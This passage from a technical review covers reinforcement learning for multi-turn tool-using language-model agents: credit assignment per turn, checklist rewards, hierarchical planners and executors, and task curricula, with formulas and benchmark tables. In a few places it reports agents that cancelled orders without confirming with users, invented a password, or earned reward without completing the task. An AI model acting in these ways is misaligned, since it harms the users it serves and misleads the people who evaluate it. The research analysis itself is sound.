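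$$r_k = R \cdot \frac{e^{s_k/\eta}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\eta}}$$

If three turns have scores of 2, 1 and 0, with η = 1 and a final reward of 0.8, they get rewards of 0.53, 0.20 and 0.07. A smaller η concentrates the reward on the highest-scoring turn, and a larger one spreads it more evenly. If the final reward is zero, every turn gets zero.

Wang and colleagues tested this on a 3-billion-parameter model in three kinds of simulated conversation. As a tutor, it had to draw out the details of a mathematics problem that the student revealed bit by bit. As a doctor, it had to ask about symptoms before recommending treatment. These are the results with RLOO:

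| How the trainer assigns the final reward | Mathematics, accuracy | Documents, text overlap | Medicine, diagnosis score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it to every turn | 29.06 | 37.35 | 65.12 |
| Random split | 30.00 | 37.81 | 63.15 |
| Split by a judge model | 28.87 | 42.34 | 66.77 |
| Split by ITPO | 32.50 | 44.83 | 69.24 |

With GRPO, the judge model's split came within half a point of ITPO on mathematics and documents, but was more than eight points behind on medicine. The paper's headline gain of 34.4 percent for mathematics tutoring is measured in a score that also penalises length. That score rose by 7.5 points, about 3.4 of them from accuracy and the rest from shorter replies.

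ITPO's turn scores partly agree with human judgment. Three experts marked the best and worst turn in each of 32 conversations. The normalised version of ITPO matched 48 of their 64 choices, compared with 16 expected by chance. Gemini 3.0 Pro matched 58.

### Checklists from recorded conversations

A trainer can also state in advance what a good reply should contain. In *CM2*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) have a language model write a checklist for each exchange, meaning a user's message and everything the agent does until it replies. They filtered 310,000 synthetic tool-use conversations down to 30,000. They used 8,000 of these for imitation and another 8,000, all with several exchanges and tool calls, for reinforcement learning.

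GPT-5 reads each recorded conversation, works out what the user wanted in each exchange, and breaks it down into yes/no questions. This costs about 10 cents per conversation. Each item has a pass condition, examples of failure, a pointer to the evidence in the recording, and a weight. It also specifies where to look: in a tool call, a tool result, the agent's reasoning or its reply. The instructions tell GPT-5 to use only observable criteria, avoid matters of pure style, and accept different routes to the same result. For the flight change, a checklist might look like this:

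| Customer's message | Item | Weight | Required to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I need a later flight" | Looks up the booking | 0.3 | No |
| | Asks which day suits her | 0.7 | Yes |
| "Friday" | Gets the fare rules from the tool | 0.4 | No |
| | States the price, including the fee | 0.6 | Yes |

The last item depends on the one before it, so the agent gets no credit for stating a price before it has the fare rules. Some items are required because the user's messages come from the recording. If the agent never asks for a day, the recorded answer "Friday" makes no sense, so the trainer ends the attempt.

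After each of the agent's turns, a judge model checks the items. It passes an item only if the relevant part of the output is present, the pass condition holds in full, and no failure example applies. Zhang and colleagues argue that yes/no decisions vary less than open-ended scores, whose random differences GRPO can magnify. The attempt's reward is

$$R = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\sum_c w_{t,c}\,p_{t,c}$$

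where L is the number of exchanges, w is an item's weight, and p is 1 if the item passes. An agent that asks for the day but forgets the fee scores 1.0 and then 0.4, for an average of 0.7. One that looks up the booking and guesses the day scores 0.3, and the attempt ends there.

As published, the average covers only the exchanges the attempt reached. An attempt that scores 0.8 and then ends because it failed a required item therefore gets a higher average (0.8) than one that scores 1.0 and then 0.5 (0.75).

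The judge, an open model with 30 billion parameters, also simulates the tools when needed. If a call exactly matches the recording, the trainer replays the recorded result. Otherwise, the judge makes up a plausible one. This let Zhang and colleagues train with more than 5,000 tools without building any, though the training took 64 GPUs for 680 hours.

The figures below are benchmark scores. ToolSandbox is another test of conversations with tools.

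| Model | τ²-bench | BFCL, multi-turn | BFCL, web search | ToolSandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B model after imitation | 18.59 | 19.37 | 14.00 | 56.19 |
| Then imitation on the second 8,000 conversations | 18.36 | 26.75 | 13.50 | 55.32 |
| Then CM2 on them instead | 26.76 | 36.50 | 27.50 | 68.20 |
| The judge model itself | 32.03 | 34.25 | 20.50 | 65.24 |

The comparison between the second and third rows is strong evidence for CM2, because both models started from the same point and used the same conversations. The trained agent also beat its judge on three of the four tests. It did worse on τ²-bench, where conversations can exceed 30,000 tokens, three times the limit in training. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a stronger 8B model on 5,000 conversations modeled on τ²-bench's airline and retail tasks. Its average score rose from 32.00 to 41.39, compared with 32.81 after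 imitation. Its score on telecom tasks, which the training data didn't cover, rose from 22.37 to 37.00.

### Detailed judgments, one score per attempt

CM2 judges many details but gives the agent a single score per attempt. Zhang and colleagues compared this with computing separate advantages for each exchange and each turn. With finer credit, the agent improved faster at first, but its training collapsed sooner and more severely. They think finer credit feeds the judge's errors into the updates more often, while averaging over an attempt cancels some of them out. For this comparison, they give reward curves but no benchmark scores. They also didn't train a version with one overall judgment instead of a checklist, so the benefit of the checklist is uncertain.

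In *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Interactive Multimodal Tool-Use Agents*, Tan, Qu and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern on τ-bench's retail tasks. An agent rewarded only for the outcome became overconfident and cancelled orders without confirming with the user. In their method, TARL, GPT-4.1 reads the whole conversation and the correct tool calls, then scores each turn 1 if it is sound, 0 if it has a minor problem, or −1 if it contains a serious mistake. At most one turn can get −1.

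Success at the task earns 10 points, sound turns earn up to 5 in total, and a serious mistake subtracts 5. A failed attempt with eight sound turns out of ten, one minor problem and one serious mistake therefore scores 8 × 0.5 − 5 = −1. A flawless attempt scores 15.

Qwen3-8B solved 42.6 percent of the tasks before training, 51.3 percent after GRPO with outcome rewards, and 53.9 percent with TARL. Adding mathematics problems to the TARL training, which encouraged the model to keep checking its reasoning, raised this to 57.4 percent. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 115 tasks, so the judge's scores alone added only about three solved tasks over GRPO with outcome rewards.

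PPO let Tan and colleagues place each score at the end of its turn, but training became unstable and the model earned less reward than when trained on the outcome alone. Giving every token the pooled score worked better. They suspect that placing scores turn by turn relies too heavily on the judge being right and penalizes turns after a serious mistake too little.

Turn rewards can still work in customer service if they are well designed. *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026) combines turn-level GRPO with discounted later rewards and a weaker outcome signal. This raised success rates on τ-bench's airline tasks from 58.0 to 69.5 percent for a 30-billion-parameter model and from 63.8 to 66.7 percent for a 4-billion-parameter model. In the same paper, naively designed turn rewards lowered performance by up to 14 points.

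### How simulated users differ from real ones

Most of these agents learned from simulated users, who can behave differently from real customers. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in τ-bench's 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. Their similarity index runs from 0 to 100 and covers conversational behaviour, task outcomes and ratings of the agent. Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, and the best simulator scored 76.0.

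The simulated customers were too cooperative. They tended to give all their information at the start and showed little real uncertainty, and when the agent made a mistake, they quietly changed course instead of objecting. An agent trained with them would get little practice with customers who leave out details, such as which day suits them. Simulated and real customers differed less in task outcomes. Success rates differed by an average of 0.08 between groups of people, and by 0.10 between people and the closest simulator.

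Models also gave ratings that were too high. GPT-5.1 overrated how human the agent seemed by 55 percent of the rating scale, and its overall quality by 18 percent. Better judges wouldn't fully solve the problem, because τ-bench's own pass/fail reward was largely unrelated to how people rated the conversations. Trainers also can't count on stronger models to make better simulated users, because outside the GPT family, models with more general ability didn't reliably behave more realistically. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, also concludes that simulated users are unreliable substitutes for people in tests of agents.

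Real users can also make a task easier. When people replaced GPT-4o as the user in one of UserRL's guessing games, the 8B agent's score rose from 0.56 to 0.78. GPT-4o mostly answered "yes", "no" or "maybe", while people offered hints. CollabLLM gives more direct evidence that training with simulated users can help real ones. In a study with 201 people writing documents, satisfaction with the trained model was 17.6 percent higher than with the original, and the work took 10.4 percent less time. Some complained that the assistant asked for information they had already given.

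Zhang's survey recommends checking a judge's turn scores against the results of alternative actions taken from the same point. In the flight-change example, a trainer would return to the customer's first message, have the agent ask in some attempts and guess in others, and compare the success rates. This is straightforward with a simulated customer, but a real customer would remember the earlier attempts.

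## Training a planner and an executor at two levels

In a hierarchical policy, a high level (the planner) sets a subgoal and a low level (the executor) acts on it, often for several turns. At each turn, a switch determines whether to keep the subgoal or set a new one. For example, an airline agent can make finding the booking its subgoal, spend a few turns on that, and then choose the next one, without reconsidering the whole request at every turn. The idea comes from options in reinforcement learning, but a language model can write any subgoal in plain words, whereas options usually came from a fixed list.

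| Turn | Switch | Subgoal | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | New | Find the booking | Search by surname, which gives two matches |
| 2 | Keep | Find the booking | Search by email address |
| 3 | New | Find a later flight | Search Thursday's flights |
| 4 | Keep | Find a later flight | Search Friday's flights |
| 5 | New | Change the flight and quote the price | Check the fare rules |
| 6 | Keep | Change the flight and quote the price | Write the change |
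| 7 | Keep | Change the flight and quote the price | Tell the customer the price |

When such an attempt fails, the planner may have set the wrong subgoals, or the executor may have carried out good ones badly. A trainer can keep a single reward and divide the credit for it between the levels, or give each level its own reward.

### One reward, two levels of credit

*HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains one language model as both planner and executor. At every turn, the model writes a switch decision, a subgoal and an action, in that order, so the action can depend on the subgoal. If it decides not to switch, it copies the previous subgoal. HiPER assigns credit hierarchically, but it gives the model no list of subgoals and no reward for completing one.

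Because each turn has three parts, the policy gradient (the direction of change that raises the expected reward) also splits into three:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\sum_t \Big[\nabla\log\pi(q_t)\,A_t^{\text{switch}} + q_t\,\nabla\log\pi(o_t)\,A_t^{\text{high}} + \nabla\log\pi(a_t)\,A_t^{\text{low}}\Big]$$

Here q_t is 1 if the agent switches subgoals and 0 if it keeps the current one, o_t is the subgoal, and a_t is the action. The middle term applies only when the agent sets a new subgoal.

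HiPER builds on PPO, with a value model that makes two estimates. V^high(s) is the expected reward when the agent is about to set a new subgoal in state s. V^low(s, o) is the expected reward while it pursues subgoal o. To judge a subgoal, the trainer treats all the turns spent on it as one long step. If subgoal k starts at turn b_k, the change over its segment is

$$\delta_k = R_k + V^{\text{high}}(s_{b_{k+1}}) - V^{\text{high}}(s_{b_k})$$

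where R_k is the reward earned during the segment. (This leaves out discounting.) The advantage of choosing the subgoal is this change plus the changes over later segments, with the weight falling by 5 percent per segment.

The trainer judges actions in the same way, turn by turn, using V^low. But the sum stops at the end of the segment, where V^high takes the place of everything that happens afterwards. Suppose the agent in the table forgets the fee at turn 7, so the task reward is 0, and suppose the estimates change only when a subgoal ends:

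| Subgoal | Estimated chance of success when set | Advantage of choosing it | Advantage of its actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the booking | 0.3 | −0.25 | about +0.10 |
| Find a later flight | 0.4 | −0.37 | about +0.20 |
| Change the flight and quote the price | 0.6 | −0.60 | −0.54 to −0.60 |

If any other attempt in the group succeeded, GRPO would penalize all seven turns equally. Here, the searches become more likely because they left the agent in a better position. The failure still lowers the advantage of the subgoal choice, because that advantage includes what happened later.

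The switch gets credit for the difference between starting afresh and carrying on:

$$A_t^{\text{switch}} = (q_t - \beta_t)\,\big[V^{\text{high}}(s_t) - V^{\text{low}}(s_t, o_{t-1})\big]$$

where β_t is the probability of switching. Once the agent has the booking, suppose a new subgoal is worth 0.40 and continuing to look for the booking is worth 0.25. At even odds, switching gets an advantage of +0.075 and keeping gets −0.075.

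Peng and colleagues prove that these advantages give an unbiased gradient when value estimates are perfect and later changes are not down-weighted. Under the same assumptions, the action advantages are no noisier than those of ordinary PPO. When the estimates are imperfect, an error at the end of a segment distorts the update for every action in it. The quality of the value model matters in practice. When the researchers paired a 1.5-billion-parameter agent with a value model a third of its size, success fell from 95.3 to 87.5 percent on ALFWorld's household tasks, and from 91.3 to 39.3 percent on tasks that involve placing two objects.

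ArCHer, which Yifei Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2024, is an earlier two-level method for language-model agents. Its levels are whole turns and the tokens within them. A value model learns to estimate how good each turn is, and that estimate is used to train the policy that generates the turn's tokens. ArCHer has no subgoals that last for several turns.

### How much the prompt contributes

With a 7-billion-parameter model, HiPER succeeded on 97.4 percent of ALFWorld tasks and 83.3 percent of WebShop tasks. Peng and colleagues report that it beat GiGPO, the best earlier method they compared, by 6.6 and 8.3 points, though the scores in their results table give a WebShop lead of 8.1. The WebShop lead is less certain because they took GiGPO's score of 75.2 percent from its original paper, and GiGPO reached 84.1 percent in the iStar experiments.

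HiPER changes both the prompt and the credit method. To separate the two, Peng and colleagues also trained the other methods with HiPER's prompt, which asks for a switch decision and a subgoal. The usual prompt asks only for reasoning and an action. These are success rates on ALFWorld with the 1.5B model, averaged over three runs:

| Training | Usual prompt | HiPER's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3% | 2.9% |
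| GRPO | 71.1% | 69.8% |
| PPO | 68.2% | 81.3% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 91.1% |
| HiPER | – | 95.3% |

For PPO, the prompt alone added 13.1 points, and HiPER's credit method added another 14.0. GiGPO with the same prompt scored 4.2 points below HiPER overall, but slightly above it on the two-object tasks (92.9 against 91.3 percent).

The 14 points aren't all due to better credit assignment, though. HiPER also gives the agent a small penalty for every turn on which it keeps its subgoal, to stop it from pursuing one subgoal for the whole attempt. Without this penalty, success fell to 76.6 percent, below PPO with the same prompt. With penalties from 0.1 to 0.5, success ranged from 90.9 to 95.3 percent. At the best setting, 0.3, an agent that keeps its subgoal on ten turns loses 3 points of reward, compared with the 10 it earns for success, so the penalty also favours short attempts. A PPO agent with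 the same penalty would have been a fairer baseline.

HiPER doesn't check whether the agent reaches its subgoals. In one published attempt at cooling a cup and putting it in a cabinet, the agent's subgoal was to "find and cool a cup", but it replaced that subgoal as soon as it had the cup, before cooling it. In a WebShop attempt, the agent's first subgoal restated nearly the whole shopping request. At least some of these subgoals probably work more as reminders of the task than as a plan.

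### Planners and executors that don't fit together

If each level has its own model, the planner may write plans that the executor can't carry out. *Capability-Aligned Hierarchical Learning for Tool-Augmented LLMs* (Yang, Long and Chang, 2026) gives an example in which a user supplies a username and password and asks to add migraines to a medical profile. A planner trained separately from its executor wrote only that the agent should update the profile with the new symptom. The executor needed a password, so it made one up, and the call failed.

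Their method, CAHL, trains both levels together with GRPO. The planner writes the whole plan in advance and gets the reward

$$R_{\text{planner}} = \sum_{v \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{1}[v \text{ appears in the plan}] + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \text{score}(a_j, g_j)$$

The set 𝒱 contains the argument values in the reference calls, such as the password. The second term compares the executor's outputs a_j with the reference steps g_j. An exactly matching tool call scores 1, a text reply scores by its similarity to the reference, and anything else scores 0. The executor's reward is

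$$R_{\text{executor}} = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{syntax}} + R_{\text{meaning}}$$

The format score is 1 if the format is correct. The syntax score is 1 if the arguments fit the tool's schema, −1 if they don't, and 0 if there is no call. The score for meaning gives partial credit for matching the reference call, much as ToolRL does.

For each request, the planner writes two plans. The executor makes four attempts at each subtask, learns from their scores, and continues from the best one. The planner then learns from the results of both plans. The executor therefore trains on the kind of subtasks it will receive, and the planner gets a lower reward when the executor can't follow its plan. But continuing from the best of four attempts makes the executor look more capable than it will be in use.

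The planner's reward depends only partly on the executor. Suppose a flight change needs a booking reference, a flight number and a date. A plan that names all three earns 3 even if every call fails, the same as a plan that names two and leads to perfect execution. When the values are in the customer's message, the planner can earn the reward for naming them by copying the message into the plan.

Yang and colleagues tested what happens when only one level learns. The figures are percentages from the BFCL and API-Bank tool-use tests, with a 7B model:

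| Training and use | BFCL, overall | BFCL, multi-turn | API-Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent (ToolRL) | 56.96 | 13.25 | 61.81 |
| Planner trained, executor frozen | 50.34 | 11.37 | 67.50 |
| Executor trained, planner frozen | 53.30 | 15.25 | 73.03 |
| Both trained together | 61.10 | 18.75 | 75.54 |
| The executor from joint training, used alone | 59.24 | 20.52 | 73.37 |

Adding a second level can hurt performance. On BFCL overall, both versions with a frozen level did worse than the single agent. Kimi K2.5's developers also froze their subagents, but those were copies of a far stronger model and could presumably follow most sensible instructions.

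The last row suggests that most of the gain came from training a better executor. Using the planner as well added only about two points on each test, and the executor did better without it on multi-turn tasks. The planner was more useful for recognising requests that no tool fits, where accuracy was 79.43 percent with it and 67.03 percent without it. The planner also requires more time and memory. CAHL took 13.2 seconds on multi-turn tasks, compared with 7.8 for ToolRL, and its training used more than twice the memory.

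### Rewarding only the executor

*Multi²* (Park and Kwon, 2026) trains the planner by imitation alone and uses reinforcement learning only for the executor. The training data comes from recorded attempts by GPT-4 Turbo, which a program divides into subgoals and the actions taken under them. The planner learns to reproduce the subgoals. The executor learns first from the recorded actions and then by reinforcement learning on new attempts, with a penalty for drifting too far from what it learned from the recordings.

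In ALFWorld and in TextCraft, a game of making items from recipes, the executor's reward is

$$r_t = \mathbb{1}[\text{current subgoal completed}] + \mathbb{1}[\text{whole task completed}]$$

In ScienceWorld, a simulation of simple experiments, it gets the environment's own progress score instead. Park and Kwon tried each combination of training methods with Llama 3.1 8B. The ScienceWorld figures are average progress scores, and the others are success rates. The ScienceWorld and ALFWorld tasks resemble those seen in training:

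| Planner | Executor | ScienceWorld | ALFWorld | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Imitation | 60.5% | 49.6% | 22.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | Imitation | 48.8% | 53.6% | 12.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | 57.6% | 56.2% | 18.0% |
| Imitation | Reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 57.9% | 35.6% |

In Multi², reinforcement learning on both levels did worse than on the executor alone. This seems to contradict CAHL, but the two planners had different prior training. Multi²'s planner and executor were trained on the same recordings, so they already used the same kind of subgoal. CAHL's frozen planner appears to have been a general model with no training for the role. The two levels have to match in the subgoals they use, and either shared examples or joint training can achieve that.

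After this training, the planner rarely caused failures. Park and Kwon attribute only 2 of 54 failures on familiar kinds of ALFWorld task, and 4 of 68 on unfamiliar ones, to bad subgoals. The executor caused most failures, which is a reason to apply the reinforcement learning to it.

Each level has its own adapter, a small set of added weights on top of a shared model. With one adapter for both, success on TextCraft fell from 35.6 to 11.1 percent. HiPER uses a single set of weights for both levels without obvious harm, so whether the levels need separate weights may depend on how they learn. The two methods' overall scores aren't comparable, because HiPER's prompt lists the allowed actions at every turn. It is also unclear how much the subgoal rewards helped, since Park and Kwon didn't train the same executor without them.

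Rewarding an executor for completing subgoals is risky because it can complete a bad subgoal perfectly. Suppose the planner asks for a Thursday flight when only Friday suits the customer. Under Multi²'s rule, an executor that finds a Thursday flight earns a reward of 1. CAHL compares the executor's call with the reference, so the executor earns more by ignoring the plan and choosing Friday. In HiPER, if the value model correctly estimates that a Thursday flight is no use, finding one barely changes the estimated chance of success, so the action gets an advantage near zero.

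### Rewarding the plan inside a single agent

A trainer can also reward planning without a separate planner. *ParaAgent* trains one 4-billion-parameter model that alternates between searching for tools in a library of about 50,000 and running the ones it finds. Before running any tools, the agent writes a plan that lists the tools, states which calls depend on others, and arranges the calls so independent ones can run at the same time. The model first learned this behaviour from examples produced by five separate agents, including a planner and an executor.

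Reinforcement learning then uses three layers of reward. The step reward checks each output's format and the plan's structure. The trajectory reward combines the quality of the answer with the share of the reference tools that the agent found and used. Between them is a reward for each phase of searching or running tools:

$$R_{\text{phase}} = \frac{g}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} L_1\,(w_1 + w_2 L_2 + w_3 L_3 + w_4 L_4)$$

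L_1 is 1 if the agent has the tools it lists, and 0 otherwise. L_2 checks the stated dependencies against a map of the tool library, and L_3 checks the order of the calls. L_4 is the share of scheduled calls that ran successfully. The gate g is the answer's score, limited to between 0 and 1.

These are success rates on two sets of tool-use tasks:

| Training | ToolBench | API-Bank |
|---|---|---|
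| All three rewards, normalised separately | 49.66% | 24% |
| The same rewards, added before normalising | 47.02% | 14% |
| No gate on the phase reward | 40.56% | 20% |
| No phase reward | 44.56% | 18% |
| No step reward | 44.21% | 14% |

The API-Bank set has 50 tasks, so a two-point difference there is one task. On ToolBench's 765 tasks, the ungated phase reward gave a lower score than no phase reward. The trainer checks a plan only against the tools the agent listed. An airline agent that never lists the fare-rules tool can write a consistent plan for changing the flight, earn the phase reward, and still quote the wrong price.

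### Preferences at three sizes

The methods above need new attempts throughout training. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Solving the Granularity Mismatch*, instead collect attempts once and learn from pairs of better and worse behaviour through DPO. Their method, Hierarchical Preference Learning (HPL), first trains a model to imitate expert attempts. A frozen copy of this model then produces alternatives, which HPL compares with the expert's behaviour at three sizes:

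- Whole attempts show which attempt had the better outcome, but not which part of it mattered.
- At the level of single steps, the frozen model takes over from the expert at some point and finishes the task. The trainer compares its continuation with the expert's.
- Groups of actions, such as all the turns spent finding a booking, lie between the two. The frozen model starts from the same point as the expert and writes a group of the same length.

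Gao and colleagues tried four ways of dividing attempts into groups: using a fixed number of groups, using a fixed number of steps per group, cutting where the model becomes uncertain, and asking GPT-4o to mark the subtasks. To estimate a group's reward, they have the frozen model finish the task several times from that point and average the results, much as *Math-Shepherd* scores a step.

With a limited number of trial completions, estimates for groups of steps are more precise than estimates for single steps. Suppose a trainer can run 60 completions for an attempt with 12 steps. That is five per step, or 15 per group of three steps. If half the completions succeed, the standard error of each estimated success rate is about 0.22 for a step and 0.13 for a group.

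HPL orders the group pairs by difficulty, which it measures by the length of the group and the gap in estimated reward between the expert's group and the alternative. A large gap makes the better group easy to recognise. Dividing each measure into three levels gives nine sets of pairs. Training starts with short groups with large gaps, then adds short groups with medium gaps and medium-length groups with large gaps, and finally adds all the remaining sets at once.

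The estimated gaps can be unreliable. If the true success rates after two groups are 70 and 60 percent, and the trainer runs ten completions for each, the estimate of the 0.1 gap has a standard error of about 0.21. Many pairs will therefore look easier or harder than they are. Gao and colleagues report that HPL beat earlier methods on three agent benchmarks, and they call the two-way ordering crucial for handling both simple behaviours and long sequences.

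## How a curriculum picks the next task

Hierarchical Preference Learning sorts recorded behaviour by difficulty before training starts. A trainer who collects new attempts from the agent has to keep choosing tasks during training, because the most instructive tasks change as the agent improves.

### Which tasks produce a useful group

Under GRPO, a group of attempts is useful only if its results differ. If the agent completes a task with probability p, a group of G attempts contains at least one success and one failure with probability

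$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

The subtracted terms are the chance that every attempt succeeds and the chance that every attempt fails.

| Success rate | Useful groups, 8 attempts | Useful groups, 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 28% |
| 5% | 34% | 81% |
| 10% | 57% | 97% |
| 20% | 83% | over 99% |
| 50% | 99% | over 99% |
| 80% | 83% | over 99% |
| 95% | 34% | 81% |

An agent's success rate falls quickly as tasks get longer. If it gets each step right 70 percent of the time and can't recover from errors, it completes a five-step task 17 percent of the time and a ten-step task 3 percent of the time. The share of useful groups of eight attempts, those with both successes and failures, is 77 percent for the five-step task and 20 percent for the ten-step task. Once the agent gets 95 percent of steps right, those shares become 87 and 98 percent, so the trainer should switch to the longer task.

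### Measuring difficulty

Counting steps is the easiest way to measure difficulty, but some steps are harder than others. An agent that gets routine steps right 95 percent of the time completes ten of them in a row 60 percent of the time. If a two-step task has even odds at each step, the agent completes it only 25 percent of the time. Counting also requires knowing how many steps a task takes. *WebRL* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used the shortest successful attempt by any of its models, which gives no figure for tasks that every model fails.

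A person, a model or a task generator can instead give each task a fixed rating. *Frontier Learning* (Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues, 2026) points out that the generator settings that seem to control difficulty interact and often don't order tasks consistently. For example, in the arithmetic game Countdown, where players combine given numbers to reach a target, an extra number lengthens the search but can also create more solutions.

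Even an accurate rating doesn't measure what the agent can do now. *RMSWeb* (2026) trained web agents on a fixed set of difficult situations. Early in training, the trainer rejected groups mostly because the agent had no competence in those situations, and later mostly because it had mastered them. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes the same mismatch for fixed training data in general.

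The agent's current success rate measures a task's difficulty directly, but estimating it takes repeated attempts, and the estimate is noisy. If the agent has a 50 percent chance of completing a task, an estimate from eight attempts has a standard error of 18 percentage points. If the chance is 10 percent, the agent still has a 19 percent chance of succeeding at least twice in eight attempts, which would make the task look only moderately difficult. A success rate of zero is also ambiguous, since the task may be hard or impossible.

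### Fixed stages, and starts that move backwards

The simplest curriculum sorts tasks into stages and trains on each stage for a set number of updates, or until the success rate passes a threshold, before moving to the next. The stages can also be different starting points in the same task, as in the R3 method from *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (Xi, Chen and colleagues, 2024).

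R3 picks points along a correct demonstration, typically five or six. The model begins training from the point nearest the end, where it has little left to do, and the trainer then moves the starting point back towards the beginning. For the flight change, the agent would first get a conversation in which it has already found the booking, chosen the flight and checked the fare rules. It would only have to make the change and quote the price.

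Learning the last steps of a task first greatly shortens the search for a first success. If an agent has a 50% chance of getting each step right, it completes a 20-step task from the beginning about once in a million attempts. If it has already learned the last 19 steps, it succeeds about half the time. Learning time can therefore grow in proportion to the task's length instead of exponentially. The reward still depends only on the final answer, though in mathematics a wrong answer earns a small credit if it is a number.

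Moving through the stages in order was only slightly better than ordinary reinforcement learning. Accuracy dropped sharply when one stage gave way to the next, which Xi and colleagues attribute to the model overfitting on the simple patterns of early stages and losing what it had learned. They fixed this by mixing all the starting points. Llama2-7B then scored an average of 4.1 points higher on eight reasoning tasks than with ordinary reinforcement learning, and 5.4 points higher than with imitation alone. Since this version mixes the stages, most of the gain seems to come from having easy starts available rather than from going through them in order.

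R3 is harder to use with agents than with reasoning models. A reasoning model's state is only its text, so the trainer can start it anywhere in a demonstration. To start an airline agent halfway through a request, the trainer also has to restore the database and the simulated customer to their state at that point.

### Raising the limit on turns

A trainer can also keep the tasks and starting points the same and change how long the agent may work. In a later project, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *AgentGym-RL*, did this with a schedule called ScalingInter-RL. The limit h on the number of turns rises after every Δ training steps:

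$$h_{t+1} = h_t + \delta_h$$

A limit of five turns rules out a flight change that takes seven, so at first the agent can learn only from shorter requests and has no turns to spare for repeated searches. Later, higher limits let it try longer sequences of actions and recover from mistakes. The paper calls the increment δ_h adaptive, but in its experiments the limit changes at preset fractions of the planned training steps.

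The motivation came from search tasks. With a limit of ten turns from the start, the agent improved quickly and then collapsed. With a constant limit of five, training was stable but levelled off. The rising limit avoided the collapse and ended higher. These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter model, with the numbers of tasks inferred from the percentages:

| Environment | Without the schedule | Rising limit | Additional tasks solved |
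|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (websites) | 22.00% | 26.00% | 2 of 50 |
| Deep Search (questions) | 34.00% | 38.25% | 17 of 400 |
| TextCraft (crafting game) | 89.00% | 91.00% | 2 of 100 |
| BabyAI (grid world) | 92.22% | 96.67% | 4 of 90 |
| SciWorld (experiments) | 50.50% | 57.00% | 13 of 200 |

The rising limit did better in all five environments, which is more persuasive than any single gain. Some of the gains are smaller than the discrepancies between the paper's own baseline figures. The paper reports the WebArena baseline as 16 percent in its text and 22 percent elsewhere, and it reports what appears to be the same TextCraft baseline as 89 percent in one table and 83 percent in another.

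### Choosing tasks by success rate

A trainer can choose tasks based on the agent's results instead of following a schedule. In the basic procedure, the trainer samples a task, has the agent make a group of attempts, keeps the group if its success rate falls within a chosen range, and repeats until the batch is full. DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, uses the widest possible range, discarding only groups in which every attempt gets the same result.

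The discarded attempts still use compute. At a success rate of 1 percent, the trainer needs about 13 groups of eight, or 104 attempts, to find one useful group. Faro and colleagues measured the effect of this on problems about the probabilities of dice rolls, giving every method the same total of 256,000 attempts. They report 25.4 percent accuracy with DAPO-style filtering and 31.9 percent with uniform sampling from a fixed pool. Results with filtering varied widely between runs, so it may not be worse than uniform sampling, but there is no sign that its benefits made up for the discarded attempts.

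Another approach uses less compute by predicting which tasks will be useful before making any new attempts. VADE, another 2026 method, estimates each task's success rate from earlier results and updates the estimate during training. The estimates can go out of date because the agent keeps changing between attempts at the same task.

### Writing new tasks for the agent

Selection can't help once the agent has mastered every task in the pool, or if it can't do any of them. WebRL therefore writes new tasks between phases of training:

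1. The agent attempts the current tasks, and a trained reward model judges whether it succeeded.
2. A language model writes new instructions based on the tasks that the agent failed.
3. The value model estimates the agent's chance of success from each task's starting page, and the trainer keeps tasks with estimates between 0.05 and 0.75.
4. GPT-4o removes tasks that the websites can't support.
5. The agent trains on the remaining tasks and on selected successes from earlier phases.

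Some new tasks are clearer or easier versions of the failed ones, and others are harder. On WebArena-Lite, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 4.8 percent of the time before training, 20.6 percent after imitating worked examples, and 42.4 percent after WebRL. DigiRL, which uses reinforcement learning on a fixed set of tasks, reached 30.3 percent. The two methods also update the model differently, so the new tasks don't explain the whole gap. But when Qi and colleagues trained WebRL only on the tasks from the first phase, it improved more slowly and levelled off at a lower success rate.

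Training also had to keep the agent from forgetting what it had learned. Without stored successes to review, its performance got worse over successive phases. Results also varied with which actions it reviewed. In the first phase, the agent reached 31.5 percent when it reviewed actions it found moderately predictable, 29.1 percent with no filter, 27.9 percent with very predictable actions, and 23.0 percent with surprising ones. A penalty for drifting from the previous phase's policy further slowed the forgetting.

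MiRA, the milestone method for web agents, draws most of its training tasks from a pool of 1,573 feasible tasks that Wang and colleagues prepared in advance. After each phase, a language model picks the tasks most similar to the agent's failures. The researchers write new variants only for areas with few examples in the pool, such as map navigation.

### Training the task writer

The task writer can also learn from the agent's results. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEnv*, train a language model to generate tasks and simulate their environments, with the reward

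$$R_{\text{env}} = \exp\!\big(-\beta(\hat{p} - 0.5)^2\big)$$

where p̂ is the agent's success rate on a batch of related tasks and β sets how quickly the reward falls away from 50 percent. The agent learns through GRPO, while the simulator learns to imitate its own better-scoring tasks. The trainer leaves out batches whose success rate is more than 0.1 from the target, so this filter probably does more of the selection than the shape of the curve. Valid past attempts stay in the agent's training pool to preserve earlier skills.

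Guo and colleagues justify the target with a proof that the expected squared size of the update is proportional, within constant factors, to p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5. The proof is for a method that subtracts the expected reward. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which removes much of this effect in groups with mixed results. The success rate then matters mainly because it affects the chance of getting a mixed group. With eight attempts, that chance is at least 94 percent for any success rate between 30 and 70 percent.

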